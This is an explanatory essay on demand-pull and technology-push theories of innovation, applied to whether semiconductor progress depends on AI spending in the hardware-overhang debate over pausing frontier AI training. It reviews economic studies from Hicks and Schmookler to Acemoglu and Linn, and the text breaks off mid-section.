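# Demand-pull and technology-push theories of innovation applied to semiconductors

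## What would it mean for chip progress to be independent of AI spending?

Demand-pull and technology-push are the two classic explanations of why technologies improve. In the demand-pull view, the size and growth of a market determine how much people invent for it. In the technology-push view, advances in science and technique determine what inventors can make and when, and customers then adopt the results. Semiconductors are a natural test case for the two views because chips have improved steeply for some sixty years, and in the last few years one new use, artificial intelligence, has taken a large and growing share of the industry's sales.

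The dispute has practical consequences. If governments or companies stopped the training of frontier AI models (the largest and most capable ones) for five years, would chips be as good at the end as they would have been without the stop?

A common argument against pausing the training of larger AI models assumes that chips would keep getting better and cheaper during the pause, and that more of them would accumulate. When the pause ended, developers could use all that computing power at once, and AI capabilities would quickly make advances that would otherwise have taken years. That would leave less time to notice and fix dangers, so the pause might do more harm than steady progress. The accumulated computing power is called a hardware overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute, meaning powers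 of ten in the amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

The argument depends on the premise that compute "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI," as a commenter on AI Impacts' blog put it. Even if that is true, the argument can still fail, for example if a pause never ends or if laboratories need practice at intermediate sizes before they can use a much larger machine.

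*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how fast a laboratory should advance, expresses the same premise mathematically. It sets a laboratory's compute at time *t* to K(t) = K₀e^(Gt), with G chosen so that compute doubles every six months. A laboratory that waits a year therefore has four times as much compute when it resumes. If it used to spend half its compute on research into new capabilities, it can now carry out the planned programme with an eighth of its larger total. In the equation, G does not depend on what the laboratory or anyone else buys during that year. Gan lists this independence first among the model's limitations.

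The LessWrong essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* denies that chip progress is independent of AI spending. It argues that a pause in AI development would reduce research into better hardware, investment in new factories, and the number of chips existing factories produce. These effects need not occur together.

An older version of the overhang argument depends on chip progress being independent of AI spending. Some people concerned about AI risk used to recommend advancing AI as fast as possible, so that the best models would always occupy a good part of the world's computers and no backlog of unused hardware could form. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the argument and recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI adopted it in 2023 and then hurried to build far more computing hardware. If AI companies' orders increase the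 stock of hardware and speed its improvement, racing ahead adds to the backlog it was supposed to prevent.

### Independent of which spending?

Progress is exogenous or endogenous only relative to a particular variable. Chip progress is exogenous to AI spending if it does not depend on that spending, and endogenous if it does.

Graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best example. For years they got faster mainly because people bought video games, a very clear case of demand-pull. AI researchers later found that GPUs suited their neural networks, but they had contributed almost nothing to that market. The progress was therefore endogenous to spending on games and exogenous to spending on AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk* used this history to argue that a handful of laboratories training frontier models cannot account for all hardware demand.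 That seems right about the past, but the history is weaker evidence about the present, because chip designers have since added circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which uses numbers of eight or four bits instead of the usual 32 or 64. AI models tolerate this loss of precision but most scientific computing does not, so this part of chip progress is endogenous to AI spending.

Intel's method for moving a manufacturing process from one plant to another is a good example for the technology-push view. The economist David Mowery described it at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). Under this method, which Intel called "copy exactly", engineers reproduced the whole system down to the length of the pipes, because nobody understood the process well enough to know which details were safe to change. Mowery found that new processes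 still came largely from trial and error. A large order from a customer can pay for more trials, but it does not provide the missing scientific knowledge.

Chip progress can thus depend heavily on total demand and still depend little on AI demand. Economists express the first dependence as an elasticity of innovation to market size, the percentage change in innovation that follows a one per cent change in the market. Call it ε, and let *s* be AI's share of the chip market. If one customer's dollar counts as much as another's, and other customers buy what they did before, then for small changes:

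elasticity of innovation to AI demand ≈ ε × *s*

Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity of innovation with respect to market size (ε) is 0.5 and AI demand falls by half. If AI accounts for 10 per cent of the chip market, the market shrinks by 5 per cent and innovation falls by about 2.5 per cent, which few people would notice. If AI accounts for 50 per cent, the market shrinks by 25 per cent and innovation falls by about 13 per cent, even though the industry is equally responsive in both cases. We can therefore infer little about 2026 from the observation that AI hardly mattered to chip progress in 2012.

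The condition about other customers is not fully met either. According to TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, an AFP report, building AI data centres has taken so many components from consumer electronics that laptops, games consoles and phones have become more expensive, and higher memory prices have hurt Intel's PC business. If AI orders fell, some of those displaced buyers would return, so total demand would fall by less than AI demand.

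A pause in AI training would not necessarily reduce AI spending, because companies could use the chips for other work. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies could be required to devote all their compute to inference, which means running finished models for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an invented company that keeps its chips in use while cutting capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raising service to customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

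Customers might not pay for that much inference. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (Világgazdaság, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent 8.9 billion dollars on computing in the first half of 2026, and that only 27 per cent of it went to use that brought in revenue. Training, research and free users took most of the rest. A company in that position would need much more paid use to justify the same chip orders. Investors seem to have reasoned similarly. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that when talk of a slowdown reached the markets in September 2026, shares in Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, fell by more than 3 per cent, while shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy such chips, rose. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but they do show that traders expected a slowdown to hurt Nvidia and help the companies that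 buy AI chips.

AI spending could also fall without a pause. In November 2026, Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* described investors who had grown nervous about debt. Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, yielded almost 18 per cent. The size of a fall in orders, and how long people expect it to last, may matter more for chip research than its cause.

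### What counts as a better chip

A chip is a pattern of transistors, tiny electrical switches, on a piece of silicon. Transistor scaling means shrinking those switches so that more fit in a given area. Each new generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named after a length, such as 2 nm, that no longer matches a dimension on the chip. Moore's law is the historical pace of scaling. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the interval to two years. People came to plan around this pattern, but no physical principle requires it.

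Buyers care about something else, namely price-performance, the computing performance they get per dollar. Scaling contributes to it, but so do better designs, faster memory and plain changes in price. The price of a chip equals its manufacturing cost multiplied by the markup, the ratio of selling price to cost, so

price-performance = performance ÷ (cost × markup)

A chip designer that halves its price by cutting its markup doubles price-performance without any technical progress. A designer facing a rush of orders can raise its markup, which hides technical progress. Anyone asking whether chips would keep improving without AI spending has to choose between measuring technical progress and measuring price-performance, because a slump in demand might slow scaling while making computing cheaper to buy.

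### From a sale to a research budget

Four kinds of firm matter for AI accelerators, which are chips made or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models. Chip designers such as Nvidia design the circuits and sell the chips. Foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands build the machines that foundries and memory makers use. Mowery saw this division of labour forming around 2000, and the National Research Council recorded his observation that equipment makers had begun developing new process technology themselves. Research on better transistors is therefore done largely by the firms furthest from the customer in the supply chain.

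An AI boom could fund much more research on new chip designs than on new process nodes, because the firms that develop nodes are further from the buyer and receive less of the money. In a made-up example, a buyer pays 100 dollars for an accelerator. The designer passes 15 to the foundry and 15 to the memory maker, and those two together spend 10 on new equipment. If every firm spends a tenth of its sales on research, the designer's research budget grows by 10 dollars, the foundry's and the memory maker's by 1.50 each, and the equipment maker's by 1. Only 2.50 of those 14 dollars goes to the foundry and the equipment maker, on which transistor scaling mostly depends.

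Equipment makers' sales also depend on how fast demand grows, so they could fall if AI spending merely stopped growing. A foundry buys machines to replace worn ones, to move to a new node and to expand. For example, a foundry with 100 machines that replaces 5 a year and expands by 20 per cent orders 25. If its sales then stay level, it orders only 5, and the equipment maker loses four fifths of its business even though the foundry's own sales have not fallen. New nodes partly offset this loss, since they need new machines even in a flat market.

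Firms commit to a node years before they can sell anything made on it, so their research spending depends on the sales they expect as well as on recent sales and the cash they have. A firm may borrow or draw on reserves to keep its laboratories going if it thinks a slump is temporary, but it has little reason to do so if it thinks the slump is permanent.

### Rate, direction and quantity

Demand might change how many chips the industry makes, what kinds of chips it develops, or how fast the underlying technology advances. People discussing overhang often call all three "hardware progress" without distinguishing them.

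Much of the growth in AI computing power comes from making more chips. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, also for Epoch AI, estimates that total capacity, which includes chips already in use, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, a secondary source, cites an estimate that in leading AI supercomputers the number of chips and the performance of each chip have both grown about 1.6-fold a year, so each contributes half of the growth.

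Heffernan also cites an Epoch figure that price-performance has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Together with You's 2.5-fold figure, this implies that spending on AI chips grew roughly 1.7-fold a year, though the two figures may not cover quite the same chips. If spending stayed constant for five years and price-performance kept improving at the same rate, as the overhang argument assumes, the computing power that buyers add each year would rise about 7-fold, compared with about 98-fold on the recent trend. Most of the growth in new capacity would therefore depend on spending even if technical progress were entirely independent of it.

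A small fall in demand might not reduce output at once. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) describes demand for AI chips as still greater than supply, so chips from the first cancelled orders could go to other buyers who are waiting.

The direction of chip progress means which characteristics designers improve. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold up to mid-2025 with all those sold up to mid-2026. Their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold, while their estimated capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task of many steps, rose 4.6-fold. This capacity is the number of such tasks the chips could serve at once, each with a context of 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already in memory, according to the Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). It depends on the size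 and speed of memory and the speed of links between chips, as well as on arithmetic. In a trial with a real model, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput, so the estimated levels are somewhat uncertain.

The gap between 2.6 and 4.6 is consistent with designers responding to demand from AI companies, but also with memory and links being easier to improve that year. Chip development can also shift towards older kinds of chip. The computer scientist David Patterson told a conference in September 2026 that AI agents are raising demand for ordinary central processors, according to *How Shifts in Computing from AI Are Changing Chip Architectures* (Saxena, 2026).

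The rate of progress is the speed at which the industry learns to make better chips of any kind, whether that means denser transistors, less energy per operation or lower cost for the same function. The overhang argument depends most on the rate, which is harder to connect with demand than quantity or direction. Changes in quantity appear in sales records within months, and changes in direction appear in product designs and patents after a few years. A change in the rate might take a decade to appear, by which time governments, rival technologies and physical limits will also have affected it, and nobody can observe the chips that a smaller market would have produced. Evidence that AI spending fills factories or shifts designs towards memory is therefore good evidence about its effect on quantity and direction, but weak evidence that scaling would slow without it.

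## Does the market or the state of knowledge decide what gets invented?

Economists argued over how demand affects invention long before the first chip. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg recalled in *Science, invention, and economic growth* (1976) that most of them at first treated technical change as coming from outside the economy. The huge research budgets that followed the Second World War made this harder to believe, because companies and governments set out to find particular things and sometimes succeeded.

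John Hicks, a British economist, had already tied invention to prices in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when one input to production becomes expensive relative to others, people try to invent ways of using less of it. He called these inventions "induced". In Europe the stock of capital had grown faster than the labour force for several centuries, which made labour relatively expensive and encouraged labour-saving inventions.

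His argument addresses the direction of invention but not its amount. It also doesn't explain why high wages alone would lead engineers to concentrate on saving labour, since a firm that spends 60 dollars on labour and 40 on machinery gains as much from saving 5 dollars on either. Engineers have a reason to concentrate on labour if it is easier to save, or if the firm expects wages to keep rising. The same reasoning would apply to memory chips today. If AI companies bid up the price of memory and designers expect it to stay high, they will look for ways to use less, but they will lose interest if AI orders collapse and memory becomes cheap.

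### Schmookler's railroads

In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), the American economist Jacob Schmookler measured the amount of invention by counting American patents for railroads, farming, papermaking and petroleum refining, and compared the counts with investment in each industry. Railroads had the fullest record, with about 90,000 patents on everything from locomotives to snow removal. He averaged the figures over several years at a time to smooth out short recessions and show waves lasting a decade or more.

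Railroad patents, investment and share prices rose and fell together for about a century. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. All three then fell until about 1920, recovered during the 1920s and fell again in the Depression. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did.

Schmookler dated each patent by the year the Patent Office granted it, which made invention appear to lag further behind investment than it did. The office took about a year to grant a patent before the First World War and about two years between the wars. Allowing for this delay, he concluded that invention and investment had moved at about the same time. This still counted against the theory that waves of invention set off waves of investment, because that theory requires inventions to come first.

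Schmookler tested two possible explanations that would have rescued the theory that invention drives investment. The first was that each wave of invention caused the next wave of investment about twenty years later. Investment should then have peaked in the 1920s, but it peaked around 1910. The second was that a few great inventions drove investment, and the mass of small patents hid their effect. To test this, he used an assistant's chronology of about 250 important railroad inventions and settled doubtful dates so that the inventions would lead investment. Even so, they led it at only six turning points, lagged it at six, and coincided with it at two.

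Growth in railroad output and employment usually turned up or down between one and seven years before investment did. Schmookler inferred that rising traffic strained the railroads' capacity, the railroads bought equipment, and inventors worked on the equipment that was selling. He argued that the reward for an invention depends on how many units the inventor will sell, but the cost of making it does not. For example, a better brake might cost 1 million dollars to develop and earn its maker a profit of 2 per cent of all brake sales. If the industry sells 30 million dollars' worth of brakes, the profit is 600,000 dollars and the maker drops the idea. At 100 million, the profit is 2 million and the maker goes ahead. Many companies also set their research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales, which ties research directly to demand.

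Schmookler could not tell whether investment caused invention or whether the same outside forces moved both. The inventions that founded the railroad industry obviously came before any investment in it. Farm patents fell after 1915 while investment in farm machinery drifted upwards, and in papermaking he thought major inventions might have led investment. He compared economic change and knowledge to the blades of a pair of scissors. In *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity* (1962), he still emphasized demand and wrote of a chronic tendency for technology to lag behind it.

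Schmookler's assistants looked for scientific discoveries that had prompted any of the roughly 1,000 important inventions in the four industries he studied, and found one or two. This is weak evidence that discoveries rarely prompt inventions, because most of the records didn't mention any stimulus. Schmookler thought that chemistry had made many of the refining and papermaking inventions possible without prompting them, because inventors drew on it when they needed it.

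Schmookler's book *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) compared industries of different sizes. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports that in his samples of up to 23 industries, investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents on capital goods (production equipment). An industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many of these patents (an elasticity of about 1).

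### Needs, demand and the supply of inventions

Rosenberg's reply, first published as *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), was about supply. Schmookler had in effect assumed that, given the science of the day, inventors in every industry could produce as many inventions as customers would pay for, at the same cost per invention. Rosenberg answered that some inventions are much harder than others, and that some are impossible until the necessary science exists. In medicine, his best example, people badly wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries and paid for treatments that did not work, but effective ones came only after bacteriology. Mokyr, in *Induced technological change and the history of Medicine*, takes from Rosenberg the general point that demand can induce new technology only where the technological capability already exists.

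A textbook model of supply and demand makes the disagreement exact. Let Q be the number of inventions a year, p the reward for each one, D the size of the market and S the state of knowledge. Suppose that the demand for inventions is Q = D × p^(−δ) and the supply is Q = S × p^η. Here δ measures how sharply buyers cut back when inventions cost more, and η how readily inventors respond to a higher reward. Setting supply equal to demand gives

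Q = D^(η/(η+δ)) × S^(δ/(η+δ))

The exponent on D is ε, the elasticity of innovation to market size in the earlier formula. If η is infinite, as Rosenberg took Schmookler to assume, ε is 1 and halving the market halves invention. If η is zero, ε is 0 and only knowledge matters, which is roughly the position Schmookler attributed to the sociologist William Ogburn. If η and δ are equal, ε is 0.5 and halving the market reduces invention by 29 per cent.

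Other researchers had meanwhile asked companies where their innovations came from, and the answers seemed to favour demand. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes a 1969 study by Myers and Marquis, in which market factors were the main stimulus for 45 per cent of successful innovations, manufacturing for 30 per cent and technical opportunities for 21 per cent. Myers and Marquis added the first two figures and concluded that three quarters of innovations were responses to demand, but this counts a factory's wish to fix its own production line as market demand.

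Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed eight such studies and rejected their conclusion. They argued that the studies had confused human needs, which are endless, with economic demand, the quantity that buyers will take at each price. They wanted to use "demand-pull" only when the demand curve itself had demonstrably shifted. Studying only successful products makes the confusion worse, because a successful product has by definition met somebody's need.

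In an invented example, customers buy 1 million memory chips a year at 100 dollars each and would buy 3 million at 50 dollars. An engineer finds a way to halve the cost, the company cuts its price to 50 dollars, and sales triple. If a researcher asks why the company developed the process, the engineer will truthfully answer that customers needed cheaper memory. But customers would also have bought 3 million chips at 50 dollars the year before, and only the engineer's knowledge had changed since then. If new data centres open instead and customers want 3 million chips at the old price of 100 dollars, sales also triple, and the company hires more engineers to improve the product. Only this second case is demand-pull in Mowery and Rosenberg's sense.

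Chip sales pay for research, and a pause in AI training would reduce the number of chips that buyers would purchase at each price. The world would still need better chips, as people sometimes say in defense of the overhang argument, but that need funds research only to the extent that people buy chips.

The strict definition may be too narrow. The company in the first story might have financed its engineer because it knew that a lower price would triple sales. Demand would then have influenced the decision even though the demand curve did not shift. A fall in AI orders could therefore also weaken the incentive to invent if the remaining customers respond less to lower prices.

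Synthetic rubber is a real case that meets the strict definition. *An Overview of Innovation* (Kline and Rosenberg, 1986) recounts that chemists had done most of the basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap, so firms had no reason to develop a substitute. When the Second World War cut off much of the supply of natural rubber, its price rose and development went ahead, although the science had hardly changed. In contrast, Chidamber and Kon cite a case history that traces high-fructose corn syrup to medical research on cell metabolism that was not intended to produce a sweetener.

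Synthetic rubber also kept a market after the war, because wartime production had made it cheap enough to compete. Demand that lasts only a few years can thus produce a lasting improvement. If an AI boom ended, chip makers would still have the techniques it had paid for, though they might not go on finding new ones.

### Scherer's retest

Schmookler had studied a small group of mostly old industries, and the American economist F. M. Scherer checked his results on a much wider set. Scherer identified 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations received between June 1976 and March 1977, about 61 per cent of all patents issued to US industrial corporations in that period. Four students read all of them and recorded which industry had made each invention and which industries would use it. They could name one to three using industries for 8,875 of the patents. Scherer scaled the counts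 up to allow for companies outside his sample and compared the number of inventions intended for each of 245 manufacturing industries with that industry's spending.

He treated capital goods separately from industrial materials. An industry's investment accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the capital goods inventions intended for it. Its purchases of materials accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in materials inventions, and its value added accounted for 20 per cent. All these relationships were statistically significant, but even the strongest was well below Schmookler's 85 to 92 per cent. The elasticities were also lower, at 0.69 for capital goods and between 0.44 and 0.59 for materials. If the capital goods elasticity were causal, halving an industry's investment would reduce the equipment inventions intended for it by about 38 per cent.

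Scherer did not explain why invention in materials responded less. Chemists may often discover a material first and look for uses afterwards, as the corn syrup case suggests. If the result holds for chips, foundries' investment affects invention in lithography machines more than it affects invention in wafers or chemicals.

The division of labour between foundries and equipment makers need not weaken the effect of demand. Investment accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in equipment inventions that one industry sold to another, compared with 44 per cent for processes that firms developed for their own use. Steel was an exception, because American steelmakers invested heavily but attracted few inventions. Scherer suspected that their specialised equipment suppliers had let their research decline when steel capacity stopped expanding between 1955 and 1964, though he mentioned this only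 in passing and did not measure it. Chip equipment makers would be in a similar position if foundries stopped building.

Growth in an industry's output over the previous few years also modestly stimulated invention, beyond the effect of the level of investment, but fast-rising wages did not. The wage result is some evidence against Hicks's argument, although Scherer counted all capital goods inventions and Hicks's argument was only about those that save labour.

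Scherer then sorted the patents by the industry that had produced them. The producing industry's sales accounted for 24 per cent of the variation. Before running any analysis, he had divided industries into seven groups by how rich he judged their technical knowledge to be. When he took these groups into account, the figure rose to 81 per cent. In his fitted equation, an extra million dollars of sales was associated with about eight times as many patents in electronics as in mechanical industries.

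So differences in knowledge explain much of why one industry invents more than another, but demand still matters within an industry. In a logarithmic version of the analysis with the same seven groups, the elasticity of patents with respect to sales was 0.88.

Schmookler's and Scherer's patent counts do not fit chips very well. Schmookler left out motors, bearings and other devices that many industries use, and Scherer set aside about a third of his patents because their uses were too broad to assign. A new process node also has broad uses, since phones, cars and AI accelerators all use denser transistors.

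### Paradigms and feedback

Giovanni Dosi proposed in 1982 that engineers in a field share a technological paradigm, a common idea of which problems matter, which scientific principles and materials to use, and what a good solution looks like. He took the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of how science develops. Engineers who share a paradigm tend to improve their products in the same direction for many years, a path Dosi called a technological trajectory. Dosi and Richard Nelson give microelectronics as an example in a later chapter, quoted at length in Nintil's blog summary of the *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation*. Chip density, speed and cost per bit have all improved along a steady exponential path. Aircraft followed two trajectories, one civilian and one military, which suggests that customers have some influence on the direction.

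Trajectories help explain why chip firms can plan a node years before anyone orders a chip made on it, since the firms know roughly what the next improvement should be. But a steady exponential path does not show that technical knowledge alone set the pace. The chip market grew enormously over the same decades, and the path would look just as smooth if rising research budgets had made up for the growing difficulty of each improvement.

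Stephen Kline, an engineer at Stanford, and Rosenberg objected to the view that innovation runs in a line from research through development and production to marketing. In their "chain-linked" model, innovation usually begins with a design. The firm tests the design, manufactures it and sells it, and uses what it learns at each step in the next design. Engineers turn first to what they and their colleagues already know, and ask for new research only when that isn't enough. Sometimes the request produces new science. For example, Thomas Edison had to pay a mathematician to analyze parallel circuits for his lighting system.

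Kline and Rosenberg called arguments over market pull and technology push artificial because each need that firms take up leads to a new design, and each successful design changes the market. They attributed most progress to improvements made after the original invention. Power stations burned seven pounds of coal for a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1910 and less than nine tenths of a pound in the 1960s, yet few people could name a single invention responsible. Where science cannot yet predict whether a design will work, engineers have to build it, test it and try again, as Intel's engineers did with their manufacturing processes. Progress then depends on how many attempts they can make and how quickly they get results, and a firm with high sales and production can make more attempts and get results sooner.

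### What would a fall in demand do?

None of these writers had AI accelerators in mind, but their arguments give different forecasts for a long fall in chip sales.

| View | Expected effect of a lasting fall in chip sales | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure technology-push | Progress continues at the pace that science allows | Progress slows while the science keeps advancing |
| Hicks | Designers stop trying to save inputs that have become cheap; total invention could rise or fall | Designers work as hard as ever to save memory after its price has collapsed |
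| Schmookler | Invention falls roughly in proportion to sales, with little delay | Invention holds steady through a long slump |
| Dosi | Chips improve in the same direction but perhaps more slowly | Lower sales alone make firms give up on denser transistors |
| Kline and Rosenberg | Progress slows even if research budgets hold, because firms learn less from production and customers | Output halves, research spending stays level and progress does not slow |

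The usual answer is that invention needs both demand and knowledge. Even before Schmookler's railroad study, Nelson (1959) had put this in terms of profit, with demand determining what an invention will earn and scientific knowledge determining what it will cost to make. If the view is stated only as "both matter", it is compatible with any outcome. Its defenders could attribute a slowdown in chip progress after a slump to demand, and continued progress to the stock of knowledge.

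Giving ε a specific value, such as 0.5, makes the claim testable because evidence could show that value to be wrong. The equation also multiplies D by S, which implies that the same increase in demand should produce more inventions where knowledge is richer. Scherer's figures for electronics and mechanical industries fit this prediction, though firms in some industries patent more readily than in others, which may exaggerate the contrast.

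Kline and Rosenberg's argument implies that S grows with past production, a feedback that the equation leaves out. A slump would therefore reduce invention at once and again later, when engineers had less experience to draw on. Two chip makers with equal research budgets but very different output should increasingly differ in how much they invent. An estimate of ε from the first year or two of a slump would miss most of the delayed effect.

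To measure any of these effects, a researcher needs a market that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to what inventors knew. Scherer's comparison between industries does not provide one, because an industry may be large because its inventions were good. Schmookler's railroad case is closer, since railroads lost traffic to cars and trucks, but the car was itself an invention. Economists have since found better cases in medicine, where an ageing population changes the number of patients whatever chemists know how to make.

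## How much does a larger market raise innovation where it can be measured?

Good inventions enlarge markets, so the correlations that Schmookler and Scherer found may exaggerate the effect of demand. They can also understate it. When several firms bring out good products at once, competition pushes prices down, and the market may shrink in dollars even though invention is strong.

Researchers can avoid both problems by studying how population ageing affects drug development. The number of Americans who turned 50 in 1996 depended mostly on the number of births in 1946, which drug research in the 1990s could not affect. If the number of new drugs for middle-aged people rises as that age group grows, while the number for young people falls, demand is the likely cause.

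### Why sales should attract research

The basic model compares a fixed research cost with expected sales. Suppose a new product costs F dollars to develop. Buyers will spend R dollars on products of this kind, and sellers keep a share μ of that after paying for production. If N equally good products divide the market, each earns μR/N. Firms keep entering as long as this is more than F, so they stop when

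N = μR / F

The number of products is then proportional to the size of the market, so the elasticity of innovation to market size (ε) is 1. This result depends on F being the same whether a product sells a thousand units or a million.

Competition makes the number of products grow less than in proportion to the number of customers. Suppose there are *m* customers and the profit on each falls as the number of firms N rises, so that it equals t/N, where *t* is a constant. Each firm serves m/N customers and earns mt/N², and entry stops when this equals the entry cost F, at N = √(mt/F). Doubling the number of customers then raises the number of products by only 41 per cent. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, derive a square-root rule of this kind for drugs. In this model, revenue also rises by only 41 per cent because prices fall, so the elasticity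 of the number of products with respect to revenue is still 1.

The elasticity to revenue, ε, is below 1 only if the cost of an invention, F, rises with the number that firms attempt, N. If F grows in proportion to N^k, ε = 1/(1 + k). With k = 1, for example, 10 per cent more inventions raise the cost of each by 10 per cent, and ε is 0.5. A low elasticity therefore suggests that firms have already made the easy inventions, or that regulators demand more of each new product.

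Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), use a different model in which only the best drug of each type sells. Let *a* be the number of new drugs that a dollar of research produces, π the yearly profit from owning the best drug, *r* the interest rate and *n* the number of new drugs per year. An owner earns π until a better drug arrives, so the position is worth π/(r + n). Firms add research until a dollar of it yields a dollar of expected value, which means a × π/(r + n) = 1, or

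n = aπ − r

Profit is a fixed share of sales in this model, so invention is roughly proportional to the market when interest rates are low. The model also allows for technology-push, because science can raise *a* in one field and not in another. If differences in *a* are large enough, they will determine where research goes, and market size will hardly matter. We can't tell from the model alone whether differences in *a* or in market size have the larger effect.

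### Market size against price

Acemoglu had already used the market-size effect in directed technical change, his theory of why firms improve one kind of technology and not another. Technologies that go with an abundant input, such as skilled labour in a rich country, have many potential users, which is the market-size effect. A scarce input is expensive, however, so a technology that gets more out of it is worth more per unit. Acemoglu called this the price effect.

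In the simplest case, making an input 1 per cent more productive is worth 1 per cent of what firms spend on it. Suppose the supply of memory chips falls by 10 per cent. If buyers have no good alternative and the price rises by 20 per cent, spending on memory rises by 8 per cent and inventors have more reason to work on it. If buyers can easily switch and the price rises by only 5 per cent, spending falls by 5.5 per cent and inventors have less reason to work on it. The price effect is therefore stronger than the market-size effect when substitutes are poor (an elasticity of substitution below 1) and weaker when they are good. Hicks's argument about expensive labour lacked this condition.

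Studies of energy provide some evidence on the price effect. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners sold at Sears, an American department store. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but not much more efficient. Over the next ten years, its cost hardly changed but its efficiency improved greatly, which Newell and his co-authors attributed to higher energy prices. David Popp (2002) found a strong positive relationship between energy prices and patents for energy-saving technologies.

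In a draft of their paper, Acemoglu and Linn (2003) warned that these findings do not establish causality. Governments began to regulate and fund energy efficiency at about the time of the 1970s oil shocks, so policy may explain some of the change. Reverse causation seems a small worry, because inventors of air conditioners did not cause the oil shocks. The findings also concern the direction of invention, not its total amount. Engineers who were making air conditioners more efficient had apparently stopped making them cheaper, so total progress may not have changed.

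### Drugs for the baby boomers

Acemoglu and Linn sorted American prescription drugs into 33 categories by the illnesses they treat and the ages of the patients. They used household surveys for 1996 to 1998 to work out what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They then held those shares fixed and let only each age group's total income change.

For example, suppose the young spend 0.1 per cent of their income on a type of drug and the middle-aged spend 0.3 per cent, and each group earns 400 billion dollars. The potential market is 1.6 billion dollars. If the income of the young falls to 300 billion and that of the middle-aged rises to 500 billion, the potential market grows by 12.5 per cent to 1.8 billion without any new invention.

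Acemoglu and Linn compared these potential markets with the drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each five-year period between 1970 and 2000. When a potential market was 1 per cent larger, about 6 per cent more drugs entered it, many of them generics (copies of existing drugs). Without generics, the increase was 3.8 per cent. For the 442 drugs with a new active ingredient, it was 3.5 per cent, or 5.8 per cent when they used the market's size five years later. Their 2003 draft gave a range of 4 to 6 per cent with generics included. The published article gives about 4 per cent for non-generic drugs and 4 to 6 per cent for new active ingredients.

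These numbers look far too high for the simple model, in which 1 per cent more sales brings 1 per cent more products. The reason seems to be that they measure the response to growth in potential markets, not in sales. Using a survey of doctors, Acemoglu and Linn found that actual use of a category rose by about 4.1 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in its potential market. Dividing the elasticity to potential market size, 3.8, by 4.1 gives an elasticity to actual use of about 0.9, close to the 1 that the model predicts.

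I would not lean too heavily on that division.

Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that people in the growing categories may have taken more drugs partly because better ones had appeared. The demographic method was meant to exclude this reverse causation. The evidence that demand has some effect is stronger than the evidence that the elasticity is 1.

The main result held in many checks, and hardly changed when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for public research funding, the years of life lost to each disease, or earlier trends in approvals. But when they excluded antibiotics, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell from 3.8 to 1.7 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Patents showed no significant response to American demographics, although they did respond to population changes across the rich countries as a whole five and ten years later.

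Acemoglu and Linn measured how companies divide research between categories, not how much research they do in total, and this limitation matters more for chips. Their equations include a separate term for each five-year period, which absorbs anything that raises or lowers approvals of all drugs together. If every market doubled at once, these terms would absorb any resulting rise in approvals, and the estimated effect of demand would not include it. When Acemoglu and Linn left the terms out, the response fell from 3.8 to 0.22 for non-generic drugs and from 3.5 to 0.41 for new active ingredients. Other things also changed between 1970 and 2000, so the lower figures are not clean estimates of the effect on total research, but they are a reason to doubt that total research responds as strongly as its division between diseases. A company can move chemists from antibiotics to heart drugs fairly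 easily, but the industry has to find more chemists if it wants to expand research on all drugs.

### A lower estimate from worldwide sales

Dubois and colleagues used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted only new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active substance. They defined market size as the sales, over about twenty years, of the drugs launched in a given period. Since their data covered only eleven years, they estimated the remaining sales from the typical sales pattern of each class of drug. To isolate changes in revenue that came from outside the industry, they used population, national income and the number of deaths from the relevant diseases.

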